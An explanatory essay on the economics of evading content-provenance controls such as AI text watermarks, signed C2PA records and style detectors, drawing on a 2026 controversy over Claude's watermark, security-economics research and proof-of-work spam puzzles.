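# Provenance controls that make evasion costly rather than impossible

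## Provenance controls and what it means to evade them

A provenance control is a technical or legal measure that helps people tell where a piece of content came from. A newspaper may want to know whether a photograph came from a camera or an image generator, and a teacher may want to know whether a pupil or a chatbot wrote an essay. Examples include invisible patterns in AI-written text, signed notes attached to image files, and laws that require companies to add such patterns or notes. People can evade nearly all of these controls, but they have to put in work, spend money, accept lower quality or take risks. A control's usefulness depends mostly on how large these burdens are for the different people who might try to evade it.

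In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced that new Claude models would watermark the text they write, to comply with new European Union rules on marking AI output. The watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers cannot see but a program with the right secret key can find. *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* (Bergmann, 2026) points out that Google had used the same method in its Gemini models since 2024 with almost no controversy. This time thousands of people argued about it online, and some cancelled their subscriptions, but hardly anyone discussed how much effort it would take to evade the watermark.

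One complaint was that nobody could escape the mark. In *Claude is marking its text*, Etzioni (2026) told users that "you can't see it, and you can't turn it off". In *No way to opt out* (2026), the Rands in Repose blogger, who writes his own books and uses Claude to proofread them, was furious that proofreading alone might mark his prose. Forbes reported that users feared a permanent "scarlet letter".

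The other complaint was that anyone could remove the watermark. Under Slashdot's *Anthropic Criticized For Adding Watermarks to Text that Claude Generates*, one commenter wrote that removal already cost almost nothing, and another that people who want to deceive would simply switch models. Guillaume Meyer, a Paris entrepreneur, built a removal tool in about five hours. By 19 August it had drawn more than 14,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*. Some people made both complaints. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’* (2026) warns that the mark will follow quoted text into an innocent person's writing, and a few lines later that once Anthropic explains the mark, "anyone can simply remove it".

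Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) note in *Watermarks Without Verification* that people dismiss watermarks as useless because they are easy to remove, or condemn them as surveillance because they can't be removed, depending on which charge suits their argument. Published measurements contradict both charges. Watermarks of this kind largely survive light editing, but thorough rewording removes them. How much rewording it takes depends on the length of the passage and the strictness of the detector, and neither camp specified these.

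The removal tools were weaker evidence of successful evasion than their popularity suggested. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported that many of them only stripped hidden characters or file data. Claude's text watermark uses neither. Meyer's tool also rewords the text, but it comes with no guarantee. In August nobody outside Anthropic could test such claims, because Anthropic had not released a detector. By early December it was offering one in private preview to regulators, news organisations, fact-checkers, educational bodies and some others, so most people who run a remover still cannot check whether it worked.

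Both charges treat the control as a switch. Either it catches everyone or it catches no one.

### Three kinds of control

A watermark is part of the content itself. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" and could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A random number would ordinarily decide between them, but in watermarked text a key and the preceding words decide. Over hundreds of such choices, this creates a pattern that someone with the key can recognise. The pattern is still there if someone pastes three paragraphs of Claude's answer into a job application.

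A signed record is a small note in a file's metadata that describes how the file was made, leaving the content itself unchanged. A cryptographic signature lets anyone check who issued the note and whether someone has altered it since. The common standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. Camera makers and photo-editing software use it. A picture exported from Claude carries such a note, and a colleague who receives the picture by email can read the note with a free checker.

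The third kind, the style detector, needs no mark. It looks for habits of machine writing, such as two that Anthropic mentions, frequent use of the word "quietly" and sentences that deny one thing in order to assert another. Pangram sells a detector of this type, and the newsletter platform Substack has built it in, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. Style detectors work without the AI company's cooperation, but their accuracy is limited by how much machine prose differs from human prose, and the difference is sometimes slight. OpenAI withdrew its own style detector in 2023, citing low accuracy. Nemecek and colleagues think part of the confusion in August came from people blaming watermarks for the failures of style detectors.

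The three also support different conclusions. A watermark match is evidence that one company's model helped produce the text at some point. Claude's key can't be used to tell whether a rival's model wrote the rest, or whether Claude wrote an essay or heavily edited someone else's. A signed record is a statement by a named party, and is as reliable as that party and its keys. A style detector estimates how closely the text resembles a model's writing.

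### Removal, forging and substitution

Here, an evader is someone who wants to benefit from content without anyone knowing its origin, or who wants others to believe a false origin. Evaders can get around a control in three ways.

Removal means taking a mark out of content that carries one. Signed records are by far the most vulnerable to it, and people remove them without noticing. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the things that strip a file's record. *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026) adds that text pasted from a document into an email loses all its file-level metadata. Edwards therefore accepts that signed records do not really work for text, though she prefers them for images. A text watermark takes more work to remove because it is in the wording, which the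 evader has to change. Style detectors don't rely on a mark, so the evader has to disguise the style instead, which also means rewriting the text.

Forging means giving content a mark or signature that misrepresents its origin. It is the gravest threat to signed records because people consult them to decide what to trust, and a false record can pass off an invented scene as a photograph. Edwards mentions a case in which someone had already hacked C2PA in high-end phones. Watermarks can also be forged. Researchers quoted in Slashdot's *Researchers Say Current AI Watermarks Are Trivial To Remove*, from 2023, found it even easier to add fake watermarks to images not made by AI than to remove real ones. A politician, for example, could use a forged watermark to dismiss an embarrassing but genuine picture as machine-made.

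Substitution means avoiding the mark by using a tool that never adds it. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* predicts that such tools will remain available from companies outside the EU's reach and as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Substitution defeats even the most robust watermarks and AI companies' signed records, because the content contains nothing to find. Style detectors work better against substitution, provided the other model has a similar style. Leaving off the record that a camera issues, by contrast, can hurt a liar, but only if viewers have come to expect one.

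### Misses and false alarms

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of marked items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of unmarked items it flags. A watermark detector computes a score for each text and flags the text if the score is above a threshold, so both rates depend on the threshold the operator chooses. Lowering it catches more marked text but also leads to more false accusations.

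Nemecek and colleagues measured this on two open-weight models, using the published version of the method that Anthropic adapted. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked passages. It caught 39% of marked passages that were 200 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 56% to 59% of those that were 400 tokens long, or roughly 300 English words.

Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 submissions of that longer length, and 100 of them carry the mark. At the better rate, the detector flags 59 of the 100 and misses 41. It also flags 9 of the 900 unmarked ones, so about one in eight of the 68 flagged submissions is unmarked. Now suppose only 10 of the 1,000 carry the mark. The same detector catches about 6 of them and wrongly flags about 10 others, so most of the flagged submissions are unmarked. To judge how far to trust a flag, the editor needs to know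 roughly how common marked text is as well as the detector's error rates.

A detector that misses 41 of every 100 marked pieces is inadequate for someone who needs to stop every piece, but it can still be effective against people who submit marked pieces habitually. If the checks are independent, a contributor who submits five marked pieces without editing them would get all five past the detector only about once in 86 attempts. An honest contributor who submits five pieces has about a 5% risk of being falsely flagged at least once.

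These figures come from public code and a simple detector, and Claude's own may do better or worse. Nemecek and colleagues found no company that had disclosed the error rates of the detector it runs. The two rates are defined for text that is either marked or unmarked. Text that a person wrote and a model then edited doesn't fit either category, and researchers have published little about how detectors treat it. Google's released detector has a third verdict, "uncertain", for scores between two thresholds.

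### Strong and weak watermarks

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues make precise the idea that a watermark should be impossible to remove. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without seriously damaging the quality of the content. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes. It must at least survive copying and pasting, and a better one might survive any edit that stays close to the original by some measure, such as the number of words changed.

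Zhang and colleagues define quality as a score Q(x, y) between 0 and 1 for how well a response y does what the prompt x asked. The score does not depend on how closely y matches the original wording, so if the prompt asked for an essay, the evader can use any other essay that would earn the same grade.

Under that definition, Zhang and colleagues prove that strong watermarks are impossible, assuming the attacker can tell a good response from a worse one and can make changes that have a fair chance of preserving its quality. Such an attacker can start from a watermarked response y and efficiently produce another, y′, that almost certainly has no watermark and for which Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y). The attacker needs neither the secret key nor a model as capable as the one that wrote the text. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

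The theorem rules out a watermark that nobody can remove. It doesn't establish how much effort or money removal would take for a particular person, because "efficient" in a proof of this kind means only that the computation stays within manageable bounds. According to the same paper, weak watermarks can make cheating or misinformation "more expensive or inconvenient" but will not stop a determined attacker.

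Claude's watermark is weak in this sense, as Anthropic acknowledges. Some of it will probably survive light editing, but a complete rewrite will remove it. Anthropic adds that it is debatable whether a completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. That seems fair if a person rewrote it, but it is much less convincing if a second AI did, and Monash Lens expects the apps that already disguise AI-written prose to learn to do such rewriting.

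### Judging a control by its price

If no text watermark can be strong, we learn little by asking whether someone can beat a particular one. It is more useful to ask whom a control deters, how high its evasion cost is, and how much it burdens everyone else. The evasion cost is everything an evader bears by taking the least costly route available, whether in money, time, quality or the risk of punishment.

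The two complaints of August 2026, that the mark is easily removable and that it is inescapable, can both be true because they can apply to different people. Nemecek and colleagues are right that the mark itself cannot be both, but it may be easy to remove for someone who sets out to do so and very hard to avoid for someone who never thinks about it. Edwards predicts roughly this division. She expects ordinary people to accept a mark that arrives automatically, the unscrupulous to evade it, and a technically minded minority to find services without it. She compares the effort to the "hopeless history" of laws that required senders to label spam, but she still thinks the watermark will probably keep working in general consumer and commercial use, because most people who are neither technical nor criminal avoid dubious removal apps. This is a lawyer's judgement about how many people will evade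 the mark in practice, which is the right quantity to consider, but nobody has measured it yet.

A watermark that takes modest effort to evade might still deter some people. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* notes that certain users admitted they did not want clients or teachers, who expected human work, to detect the AI's part in it. These users turned to Claude to save effort. Rewriting the result takes back some of that saving, and using a removal tool that isn't guaranteed to work leaves them unsure whether they will be caught. The watermark creates no extra work for a propagandist who already runs an unmarked model.

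Provenance controls also harm people who aren't trying to evade them. Some of the editor's suspects are innocent, and an author may stop using a proofreading tool he liked even though, according to Anthropic, a few corrected commas would probably leave too little of a pattern to detect. Monash Lens adds that if readers come to treat the watermark test as authoritative, an evader who passes it looks more honest than he would have before the test existed.

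## How an evader weighs costs against gains

An evader's costs come in different forms, and putting a money value on all of them makes it possible to compare one way around a control with another. For someone who wants to get a single item past a control, a route costs

C = F/n + w + q + d + pS

Here F is the fixed cost of making the route usable, such as the hours a programmer spends writing a removal tool, and n is the number of people who share that cost. The remaining terms apply to each item: w is the work of treating it, q is the quality loss, d is the loss from delay, p is the chance of getting caught, and S is the penalty. Someone with a hundred items incurs F/n once and the other costs a hundred times.

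Sharing can shrink the fixed cost per user to almost nothing. Guillaume Meyer spent five hours on his watermark remover, which comes to $500 at $100 an hour. If each of its 14,000 GitHub stars counts as one user, that is less than four cents per person. Stars don't measure users exactly, but even with only a thousand users the figure would be 50 cents. This makes a shared break, one defeat that others can reuse, very damaging to a control. The other terms don't shrink in the same way, because every user of the remover still ends up with reworded text and runs the risk that the tool failed.

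The model also assumes that the evader chooses whichever of removal, forging and substitution has the lowest C, so that lowest C is the control's evasion cost. He evades only if his gain exceeds this cost. The gain is whatever he gets beyond what the honest alternative would give him, which for a student might be the hours saved by not writing the essay.

Suppose a client pays a copywriter for prose written by a human. Having a model write the article saves the copywriter $30 worth of time, but he loses $200 of future work if the client finds out. The figures are invented.

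| Route | Share of fixed cost | Work | Quality loss | Delay | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the article by hand | $0 | $20 | $0 | $2 | 1% of $200 = $2 | $24 |
| Run a shared removal tool | $0.50 | $1 | $6 | $0 | 10% of $200 = $20 | $27.50 |
| Use an unmarked model | $0 | $3 | $8 | $0 | 2% of $200 = $4 | $15 |

He uses the unmarked model and comes out $15 ahead. If the watermark's designers make it so robust that rewording takes $40 of work, nothing changes, because he wasn't going to reword anything. Suppose instead that the client gets better at spotting the unmarked model's style, and the chance of catching him that way rises from 2% to 20%. Using the unmarked model now costs him $51, so he goes back to rewording by hand for $24. He still evades, and his cost has risen by only $9, even though the unmarked model became $36 more expensive to use. To deter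 him, the control has to raise the cost of every route above $30.

The last term of the formula, the chance of getting caught times the penalty, comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), he assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals have much the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits. If p is the chance of getting caught, Y the gain and f the money value of the punishment, expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U converts money into satisfaction. For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − pf, so the formula can simply subtract pf.

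A 10% chance of losing $200 and a 1% chance of losing $2,000 have the same expected loss, $20, but people may not treat them as the same. Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to a change in the probability of conviction than to a change in the punishment. If evaders respond the same way, a better detector deters more than the expected loss suggests, and a heavier fine deters less. Becker also asks how many offences a society should permit, given that catching offenders costs money. The same question applies to provenance controls, because past some point preventing another evasion costs more than the harm it would cause.

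### Whom a small cost stops

Would-be evaders differ enormously in what they stand to gain. Imagine 1,000 of them, all facing the same evasion cost.

| Number of evaders | Gain each | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | $2 | $1,400 |
| 250 | $20 | $5,000 |
| 50 | $500 | $25,000 |

An evasion cost of $5 stops 70% of would-be evaders, the 700 who would gain only $2. But if harm is proportional to gain, it prevents only $1,400 of the $31,400 in harm, about 4.5%. The 50 people at the bottom of the table account for almost 80% of the harm, and $5 is trivial to them.

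Which percentage matters depends on the harm. If the evaders are posting fake product reviews, and each review misleads about as many shoppers as the next, 70% is the better measure and the control is working well. If they are committing fraud, so that the evader's gain is roughly the victim's loss, 4.5% is more accurate. If a single success is enough to cause the harm, neither figure is very reassuring.

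Robustness can also improve without deterring anyone new. In the example, any cost above $2 and below $20 stops the same 700 people. Raising it from $3 to $19 makes evasion more costly for the other 300, but they all still evade. Raising it to $21 stops 95% of evaders, though still only a fifth of the harm. Real gains would be spread more smoothly, but a laboratory test of how well a watermark survives would still measure only the cost of evasion, not how many people have gains just above or below that cost.

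### Why most possible attacks never happen

Computer security has a longer record of people deciding whether an attack is worth the trouble. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) tried to explain why estimates put the share of users who lost control of an account in a given year below 5%, even though most of the internet's roughly two billion users at the time ignored most security advice. In one survey, 90% reused passwords across accounts, and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password.

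There are nowhere near enough attackers to study two billion people individually, so the usual weakest-link model of security can't describe everybody's situation. In that model, a system is only as secure as its most easily breached part, because the attacker will look for that part and use it. This is a sensible assumption when one attacker is after one particular person.

Florêncio and Herley therefore modelled an attacker who uses one method on a large number of people, N, without knowing any of them. Slightly simplified, his expected profit is

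U = (1 − s) × Σ PᵢGᵢ − C(N)

where s is the chance that a bank or other service blocks the fraud, Pᵢ is the chance that person i falls for it, Gᵢ is what the attacker would then gain, and C(N) is the cost of attacking all N. He goes ahead only if U is positive. Since each person's precautions reduce one of the terms in the sum, the attacker faces a sum-of-effort defence: what matters to him is how careful people are on the whole. If enough of them are careful, the attack loses money and nobody carries it out, and the careless escape along with everyone else.

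A well-known example is a bank customer who has $100 in her account and uses her dog's name as her password. The password is weak, but attacking accounts like hers earns little. Suppose that 1% of customers use their dog's name, that an automated search can find the dog's name for 1%, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account per million people. If a hundred attackers have the same idea, they all reach the same account, and each gets an average of $1 for searching for the dogs' names of a million people.

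An attack can also go unused because an easier method achieves the same result. Researchers found a way to make shop terminals accept a European bank card without its PIN. Florêncio and Herley point out that criminals had little reason to use it, since the same terminals took American cards that had no such protection. The copywriter in the table ignores the removal tool for the same reason.

A provenance control can give either kind of defence, depending on who is evading it. The copywriter has one client and one article, and he will find the weakest point. A firm that plants machine-written reviews on hundreds of shopping sites is closer to Florêncio and Herley's mass attacker. It doesn't know which sites run a detector, and if enough of them do, the whole campaign becomes unprofitable, which also benefits the sites without one. So a detector that misses many items and runs on only some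 sites may still work against mass deception. The argument doesn't carry over completely, because a thief has to spend money finding out whose account is worth robbing, whereas a student already knows which essay he wants to get past the teacher.

Mass and targeted attacks differ in how their costs grow. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) calls an attack scalable if its cost is almost independent of the number of people attacked. A targeted attack takes effort for each person, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much. *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (Roitzsch, 2010) compares the two using a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If the spammer just broke even, those emails cost $2,800. An attacker who spends an hour on each person, valued at the minimum wage, reaches 386 people for the same money. To break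 even, she has to make about 900,000 times as much per person as the spammer.

She can do that only where a few people are worth far more than the rest and she can tell who they are. Wealth is distributed roughly this way; Herley notes that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. As a result, she leaves nearly everyone alone.

Mass evaders can spread F in the cost formula over a huge number of items, but not w, q or pS. Herley observes in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that any cost that rises in step with the number of targets makes an attack unscalable. A student can easily spare one minute to edit an essay, but spending a minute on each of 350 million emails would take about 2,900 working years. This protection lasts only as long as a person has to do the editing.

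Herley adds that the gain has to be averaged over every attempt, including failures, and that turning access into money is often the hardest part. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. Evaders have the same problem, because a fake review that gets past the detector still has to lead to sales.

### Evidence that attackers avoid work

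Florêncio and Herley's argument explains why attacks might be rare, but they didn't test it against records of what attackers do. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) did so in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, looking at exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a particular software flaw. Writing an exploit takes a lot of work, while continuing to use it takes very little. A work-averse attacker therefore keeps using an old one until so many people have repaired the flaw that the exploit is no longer worth using, and only then develops another.

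Their model gives the best moment to switch as

T* = (1/δ) × log[K/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × M]

where K is the cost of developing the new exploit, r the revenue from each machine, λ the rate at which people repair their machines, δ the rate at which the attacker discounts future income, and M the number of additional machines the new exploit would reach. The attacker waits longer if the new exploit is expensive and less long if it opens up many new machines. A second exploit for the same version of the same software opens up none, so he should almost never develop one.

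Allodi and colleagues tested this on records from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers over up to three years. They grouped the records into about 2.3 million observations of pairs of successive attacks and checked whether the second attack used the same flaw as the first, a flaw in a different version of the same software, or a new flaw in the same version. The model implies that the first case should be common, the second less common and the third rare.

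Repeated attacks on the same flaw were by far the most common type in all four kinds of software examined. The rest of the predicted order held for browser plug-ins but was unclear for servers, and office software had no attacks of the other two types to compare. Attackers also changed their methods slowly. For around 800 days after an attack, the next attack on a machine was more likely to use the same flaw than a new one. When two attacks came 1,000 days apart, the second still used the same exploit about a fifth of the time.

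Internet Explorer seemed to contradict the model, because attackers often targeted a second flaw in the same version. Allodi and colleagues traced this to a single pair of flaws. The published exploit for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so adding the second took almost no extra work. This explanation fits the theory well, but they found it only after the prediction had failed.

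The results are only suggestive. The statistical model accounts for around 10% of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks hit. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may reuse old exploits because few people have the skill to write new ones, or because buying the parts of an attack is difficult, and they can't rule out either explanation from their records. The reason may not matter much for provenance controls, because most evaders, whether lazy or unskilled, will probably use the first removal method that works until it stops working. Publishing ten ways to defeat a watermark doesn't show that evaders will use all ten, and a method that nobody uses may still be easy.

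Symantec's records also date from 2013 or earlier, when people wrote exploits by hand. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers what happens if AI lets an attacker make a huge number of attempts, each different from the last. If a target has k layers of defence and each fails with probability b, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets through all of them is

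L = 1 − (1 − bᵏ)ᴺ

In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time limit the risk from five attempts to one in a thousand. By the same formula, 27 such layers would limit the risk from five million attempts to the same level. Lohn concludes that modest additions to a layered defence can offset exponential growth in the number of attacks.

That is less encouraging for provenance than it sounds, because content rarely has more than two or three layers of protection, and they don't fail independently. Substitution, for example, gets around both the watermark and the signed record. Lohn's result also changes if the attacker learns as he goes and never has to beat the same layer twice. By Lohn's formula for that case, an attacker gets through ten layers of the same strength after only about 13 failed attempts on average, so the defence depends on noticing him during those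 attempts. An evader who could test his text privately against a detector as often as he liked would not risk being noticed while he failed.

### Forgers and the people who check

The copywriter's chance of getting caught depends on how hard his client looks, though he treated it as fixed. People look harder when they expect fakes. *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) models this for banknotes. Forgers decide how good to make their fakes, and everyone else decides how carefully to examine the notes they receive.

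A forger who produces x notes of face value V earns

f(v) × xV − c(q) − ℓ

Fakes of quality q cost c(q) to make. The chance that a recipient spots a fake is v, the share that gets into circulation is f(v), and the expected legal penalty is ℓ. Better fakes cost more but get past more people. The recipient weighs the effort of checking against the risk of accepting a fake that the next person will refuse. Since anyone can take up forgery, new forgers keep arriving until it is no longer profitable.

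Changing one cost then changes everyone's behaviour:

| Change | Recipients' effort | Quality of fakes | Chance of spotting a fake | Share of notes that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier penalties | Falls | Usually falls | Falls | Falls |
| Easier checking | Falls | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Cheaper forging | Rises | Rises | Usually falls | Rises |

Heavier penalties reduce forgery, but they also make people less watchful, which offsets part of the reduction. Making checks easier also reduces forgery, and it makes each check more reliable even though people put less effort into it.

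Quercioli and Smith compared the model with records of counterfeit American money, including 5.6 million fake notes that the authorities seized before they circulated and 8.5 million that reached the public between 1995 and 2004. The authorities seized about 90% of counterfeit money before it circulated in the years 1970 to 1985, but about 20% in 2000 to 2007. Quercioli and Smith attribute the change mainly to scanners and colour printers, which made passable fakes cheap. Forgers used digital methods for a quarter of the fake $5 notes that reached the public in 1995 and for 98% in 2004. For $100 notes, which people examine more closely, the share in 2004 was only 55%.

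As Canada introduced multicoloured notes in the 1970s, with colours anybody could check at a glance, the rate at which fakes of each denomination reached the public fell by between 93% and 99%. The drop was temporary, and easier checking was only part of the cause, because forgers also had to obtain colour printing, which was then rare.

Quercioli and Smith designed their theory with most of these facts in view, so its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful advance prediction would be. Records from the Federal Reserve's banks, which examine notes that commercial banks send in, are closer to a separate test. The Federal Reserve finds proportionately more fakes among the low denominations, with the $100 note as an exception. This is surprising because low-value fakes are the crudest, so one might expect the public to catch most of them first. The model's explanation is that hardly anyone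 bothers to examine a $1 note.

The same indifference is likely to be a problem for provenance. Somebody who accepts a fake $20 note loses $20, yet Quercioli and Smith estimate that the marginal cost of checking peaks at about a quarter of a cent, for the $100 note. Somebody who shares a fake photograph usually loses nothing, so he has even less reason to check. A signed record that software checks automatically and displays beside the picture should therefore hinder forgers more than an equally secure record that readers have to upload to a website. In the model, nobody ever mistakes a real note for a fake, which makes it too optimistic for watermarks and style detectors. Where detectors do make such mistakes, checking more closely also harms honest people.

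### Doubts about the model

People don't calculate F/n before handing in an essay, but the model assumes only that more of them give up as the cost of evasion rises. Becker found this claim in almost every theory of crime, though the theories differ on whether the effect is large or negligible. Habit probably helps the control, because many people who would gain from evading never think of it, but irritation weakens it. Some of the users who rushed to try removers in August 2026 may have had nothing to hide and simply disliked the idea of a mark.

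Evaders often don't know their costs, which is a more serious difficulty. Suppose the copywriter believes a removal tool's advertising and puts his chance of getting caught at 1% instead of 10%. The tool now seems to cost him $9.50 rather than $27.50, so he prefers it to the unmarked model and takes a much bigger risk than he realises. If he distrusts the advertising and guesses 30%, he won't use the tool. People are deterred by the cost they expect, and a company that keeps its detector private leaves evaders guessing, but also honest users.

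Researchers are often no better informed. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a Russian cybercrime market because the factors behind attackers' economic decisions were still "unclear and, importantly, unquantified", although the field had years of attack data. For provenance controls, even a rough estimate of what different evaders stand to gain would be an advance.

The model is weakest when the motive isn't money. Florêncio and Herley deliberately leave out attackers driven by revenge, curiosity or fame, and those targeting one particular person. Herley mentions the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his accounts and wiping his devices but caused him no direct financial loss. Governments are another exception. Quercioli and Smith attribute the best counterfeit $100 note ever made to North Korea, which printed it on bleached $1 notes using the same process as the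 real ones.

When an evader is motivated by revenge or propaganda, it is more useful to ask what he is able to do than to give the motive a dollar value and leave the formula as it is. If the only evidence for that value is that he went ahead, the formula can be made to fit any decision afterward but can't predict one. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner with a fake photograph may not care whether it is worth the trouble, but he has limited skill and perhaps one free evening. If forging a convincing signed record takes a specialist several weeks, he can't do it, however much he wants to, although an intelligence agency can.

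## Puzzles that charge for each message or visit

A proof-of-work puzzle is a calculation that a computer has to finish before another computer will accept its message or send it a web page. Someone who writes ten emails a day would hardly notice the work, while someone who sends ten million would need many machines. In the cost formula, the puzzle raises w, the work per item. A solved puzzle doesn't show where a message came from, so it isn't a provenance control. But it deters people through cost alone, and researchers have worked out in unusual detail how high that cost would have to be.

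### Postage paid in computing time

The idea goes back to Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*. One of them had come home from a short holiday to 241 emails, and they wanted to deter junk mail without charging real money for letters between friends. To send a message m at time t to the address d, the sender's computer calculates

y = f(h(m, t, d))

Here h is a hash function, which condenses any text into a short string of digits, and f is a pricing function, which takes moderate effort to compute. The sender includes y and the time with the message. The recipient's computer checks that y is correct and the time is recent, and discards the message if either check fails.

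A pricing function has to be much easier to check than to compute. Dwork and Naor give the example of ten seconds to compute and a hundredth of a second to check. One candidate is finding a square root in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a very large prime. With a prime of the size they suggest, finding the root takes roughly a thousand multiplications, while checking it takes one, because the recipient just squares the answer. Computing answers for a thousand messages must also take about a thousand times as long as computing one. And since the recipient's address is part of the calculation, a spammer can't reuse one answer for everybody on his list.

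If each message requires a puzzle that takes ten seconds to solve, someone who sends 50 emails a day uses about eight minutes of computer time. A spammer's machine can send at most 8,640 a day, so a million emails would take nearly four months.

Dwork and Naor let recipients keep a list of friends and mailing lists whose messages needed no puzzle, and a conference organiser could pay a trusted agent who knew a shortcut for solving the puzzles. They expected that someone else might find a faster way to solve them, but weren't very worried, because a person who sent little mail would do little harm, and anyone who sent a lot would raise suspicion, and people could then change the function.

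Back (1997), who didn't know of their proposal, released a simpler version called hashcash with the announcement *hash cash postage implementation*. The sender's computer appends different numbers to the recipient's name and the date until the hash of the result begins with a required pattern. Nobody knows a quicker way than trial and error, and each extra binary digit in the pattern doubles the average number of tries. In Back's example, his computer found a valid "stamp" after 57,450 tries, in about eight seconds. The recipient can check it almost instantly. Back (2002) adds in *Hashcash* that recipients should record used stamps so that nobody can use one twice. The date on each stamp lets them delete old entries.

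Back suggested that people could bounce any email without a 20-bit stamp, which he thought would put spammers out of business "overnight". At his computer's speed, one such stamp takes almost two and a half minutes on average, and a million take more than four and a half years. He assumed that spammers didn't have that much computing power.

### How hard the puzzle has to be

In 2004, Laurie and Clayton's *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* replaced such guesses with a calculation. They first estimated how many legitimate emails each computer sent. About 72 billion emails were sent each day, and 65% were spam, which left 25 billion legitimate ones. Laurie and Clayton excluded mailing lists, because nobody could solve a puzzle for every subscriber, and divided the rest among 260 million computers to get about 60 legitimate emails per machine per day.

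Next they estimated that a computer cost a spammer no more than $1 a day, including electricity and an internet connection. If he charged advertisers 0.005 cents per email, he had to send 20,000 a day from each machine to break even. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a puzzle that took 4.3 seconds would be just enough to stop him. If he also wanted $1 a day per machine for his labour, he would have to send 40,000, and a 2.2-second puzzle would be enough.

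Spammers could charge more, however, if puzzles made spam scarcer. They had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email. Laurie and Clayton put the response rate at about 0.003%, so an advertiser could afford that price if he made $33 on each sale. Some sellers of fake medicine made more than that, charging $59.95 for pills that cost them $2.50. At 0.1 cents per email, a spammer who wants $2 a day from each machine has to send only 2,000 emails a day from it, so a puzzle would have to take 43.2 seconds per email to stop him.

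This limit of 2,000 is about 33 times what the average honest machine sends. But spammers will buy computers that solve puzzles quickly, while everyone else uses the computer they already have. Even with the fairest puzzles then available, the fastest machines were about four times as fast as the slowest. Dividing 33 by four leaves a headroom of about 8, where headroom is the ratio of the activity a control must stop to the honest activity it must leave alone.

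Many spammers sent their mail through other people's computers, which they had hijacked with viruses. The owners of those computers pay for the electricity, so a puzzle costs the spammers nothing and can only limit how much they send. If spammers control a million machines, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email means limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, which requires a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve for each email.

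| Spammer's situation | Limit per machine per day | Puzzle | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges 0.005 cents, covers running costs | 20,000 | 4.3 s | 83 |
| Charges 0.005 cents, also earns $1 per machine | 40,000 | 2.2 s | 167 |
| Charges 0.1 cents, also earns $1 per machine | 2,000 | 43.2 s | 8 |
| Uses a million hijacked machines | 250 | 346 s | 4 |

The third row makes the puzzle look slightly better than it is. A spammer who charges 0.1 cents and only wants to cover his running costs needs to send just 1,000 emails a day, so the puzzle has to take 86 seconds and the headroom falls to about 4 in this row too. With the 346-second puzzle, an average honest sender's machine would spend almost six hours a day on puzzles for its 60 emails.

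A headroom of 4 might still be enough if everybody sent about the same amount of email. Laurie and Clayton checked this using one weekday's records for around 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. Although 93.5% sent fewer than 60 emails, 1.56% (roughly 800 customers) sent more than four times that number, and 0.62% (roughly 300) sent more than eight times. With a limit of four or eight times 60 emails, the customers above it couldn't have sent all their mail, though some ran mailing lists and might have been exempt.

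Hourly figures looked worse. A spammer's machines run day and night, but many people switch on their computers shortly before they write. If honest senders could solve puzzles only during the hour in which they write, the scheme would have inconvenienced 5% of users with the 43-second puzzle and 13% with the 346-second one. Laurie and Clayton concluded that proof-of-work would need a gap of many orders of magnitude between honest and dishonest use.

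Their argument applies to any control that places the same burden on everyone because it can't tell honest people from dishonest ones. The burden has to be heavy enough to stop the most determined evader the control is meant for, and light enough for the busiest honest user. For email, no burden met both requirements.

### Charging suspicious senders more

In *When Proof of Work Works*, Liu and Camp (2006) accepted most of this reasoning but varied the puzzle's difficulty with the sender's record. In their scheme, a sender with a good record solves a 10-second puzzle for each email. When a filter identifies one of his emails as spam, each of his next 14 emails requires a 350-second puzzle. After that, he returns to 10-second puzzles if he has behaved well. New senders start with 350-second puzzles.

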